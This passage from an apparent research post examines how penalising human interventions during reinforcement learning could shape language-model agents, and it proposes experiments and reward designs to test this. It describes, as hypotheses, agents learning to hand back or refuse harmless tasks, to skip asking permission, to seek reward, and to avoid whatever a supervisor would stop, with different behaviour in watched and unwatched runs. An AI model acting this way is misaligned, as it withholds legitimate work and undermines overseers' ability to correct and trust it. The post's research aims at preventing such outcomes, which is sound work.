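With the penalty alone, successful attempts become more common along with handing back, because both avoid the −1. If the agent can tell which commands will get it stopped, training removes those commands and leaves the other outcomes in the same proportion, with two tasks handed back for every four finished. The agent would then hand back a third of its tasks, up from a fifth. If it can't tell, handing back is the only reliable way to avoid the penalty, and the share of tasks handed back should rise much further.

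*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on a small artificial policy. A trait with no effect on reward became more common in training if it tended to occur with high-reward actions, and rarer if it tended to occur with low-reward ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. The strong prior policy therefore matters, because training can amplify declining in a language model that already declines a few requests, but cannot amplify parking in a robot that never parks by chance.

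The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a real training run. It predicts how common a behaviour will become from how often the model shows it before reinforcement learning starts and how well the model scores when it does. These two measurements together predicted better than the starting frequency alone. A related formula predicted the rise in reward fairly well across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a behaviour's starting share strongly influences whether it comes to dominate. A company could therefore measure needless refusals before adding a takeover penalty and estimate whether the penalty would multiply them.

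In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Their framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out very unlikely. This is because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a trick for one kind of database helps only with that kind.

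Working out what will make a person step in, and avoiding it, is also a strategy that works on every task. If it behaves like reward-seeking, penalising human takeovers across thousands of different tasks would favour it more than penalising them when one robot inserts one peg. This is an untested guess by analogy.

### What has been trained on interventions?

Only two groups trained language models on takeovers: Lauffer and colleagues, and Li, Qiang and colleagues. In both cases, a program took over at random and the student copied it. Gallego's warnings did not stop the agent or change its parameters. Çağatan and Zhao trained on ordinary rewards and included an interruption only in tests that involved no training. The work on graders and on the spread of traits concerns reinforcement learning in general.

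No published experiment seems to have penalised a language-model agent each time a person stopped it, edited its work or refused permission, and then measured what it learned. The robot evidence gives reason to expect both good and bad results. RLIF's arm learned to insert a peg, but HACO's car, when given a fixed penalty for every takeover, learned to stay still. A language model could likewise learn its task or learn to avoid acting, depending on the rest of its reward and on what its supervisors objected to.

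### What to reward, and what not to penalise

If somebody can check the result, a designer should reward finished work, because finishing distinguishes a useful agent from one that hands everything back. The check has to cover how the agent did the work as well as whether the tests pass. Otherwise it will accept runs like those in Lauffer and colleagues' study, where student models read one file twenty times.

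Designers who want an agent that accepts being stopped can also train for that directly. According to Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, OpenAI reported broad improvements from rewarding traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. The traits were trained together, so the gains can't be credited to corrigibility in particular.

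Penalising an agent when a developer refuses it permission is a bad idea, because it can give the agent a reason not to ask. Suppose the agent's planned deletion is wrong with probability p, the developer refuses every wrong request, and each refusal carries a penalty of 1. The average penalty for asking is then p. If the agent can go ahead without asking, and somebody notices a wrong deletion with probability n and also gives it a penalty of 1, the average penalty for going ahead is p × n. Since n can't be more than 1, asking never has the lower average penalty, and it has the higher one whenever some mistakes go unnoticed.

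Questions take up developers' time, so a designer may still want to discourage pointless ones. A small fixed penalty for each question, whatever the answer, does this without punishing the agent more when the answer shows it was wrong. If the penalty is 0.05 for a question and 1 for a confirmed wrong deletion, and reviewers catch half of all wrong deletions, the agent should ask whenever it is more than 10 per cent likely to be wrong, because 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Reviewing more of its work or raising the penalty for confirmed mistakes would lower that threshold.

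Stopping a run can act as a penalty even when nobody has set one. If a finished task earns 1 and an unfinished one earns 0, every run the developer stops earns 0. Dropping stopped runs from the training data removes this penalty, but it also removes the runs in which people caught mistakes. It would be better to keep them and have someone judge the agent's decisions up to the stop. If the developer wrote down a reason for stopping the run, much of that judgement already exists.

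The evidence favours training on what the expert did, leaving out the turns that made the correction necessary, and mixing corrected runs with full demonstrations. Both conclusions come from fairly small models on software tasks with automatic tests, and they assume that the expert is better than the agent. *Q-OIL* found that people often correct a well-trained robot that is already stronger than they are. If people do the same with a language-model agent, copying their corrections could make it worse.

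### The missing experiment

For a direct test, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same supervised tasks, with the same reward for finishing. One copy would lose a point for every intervention, another for every mistake a reviewer confirmed, whether or not anyone had intervened, and the third would have no penalty. Supervisors would need to watch a random selection of runs, and reviewers would need to examine every run.

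The number of interventions would be the least interesting result, since it should fall in the first copy almost regardless of what that copy learns. The researchers would learn more from how many tasks each copy finished, how many mistakes it made in watched and unwatched runs, and how often it refused or handed back tasks they knew to be harmless and possible. They would also need to include some tasks where asking first was right, to see which copies still asked.

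Højmark and colleagues' method could then show whether the takeover penalty had taught the first copy to do good work or to avoid intervention. One version of that copy would read documents describing a supervisor who steps in over deleted data but ignores untidy code, and developers who care mostly about tidiness. A second version would read documents with the two concerns swapped. If the copy had learned to do good work, both versions should follow what the developers want. If it had learned to avoid intervention, each would avoid whatever it believed the supervisor would stop.
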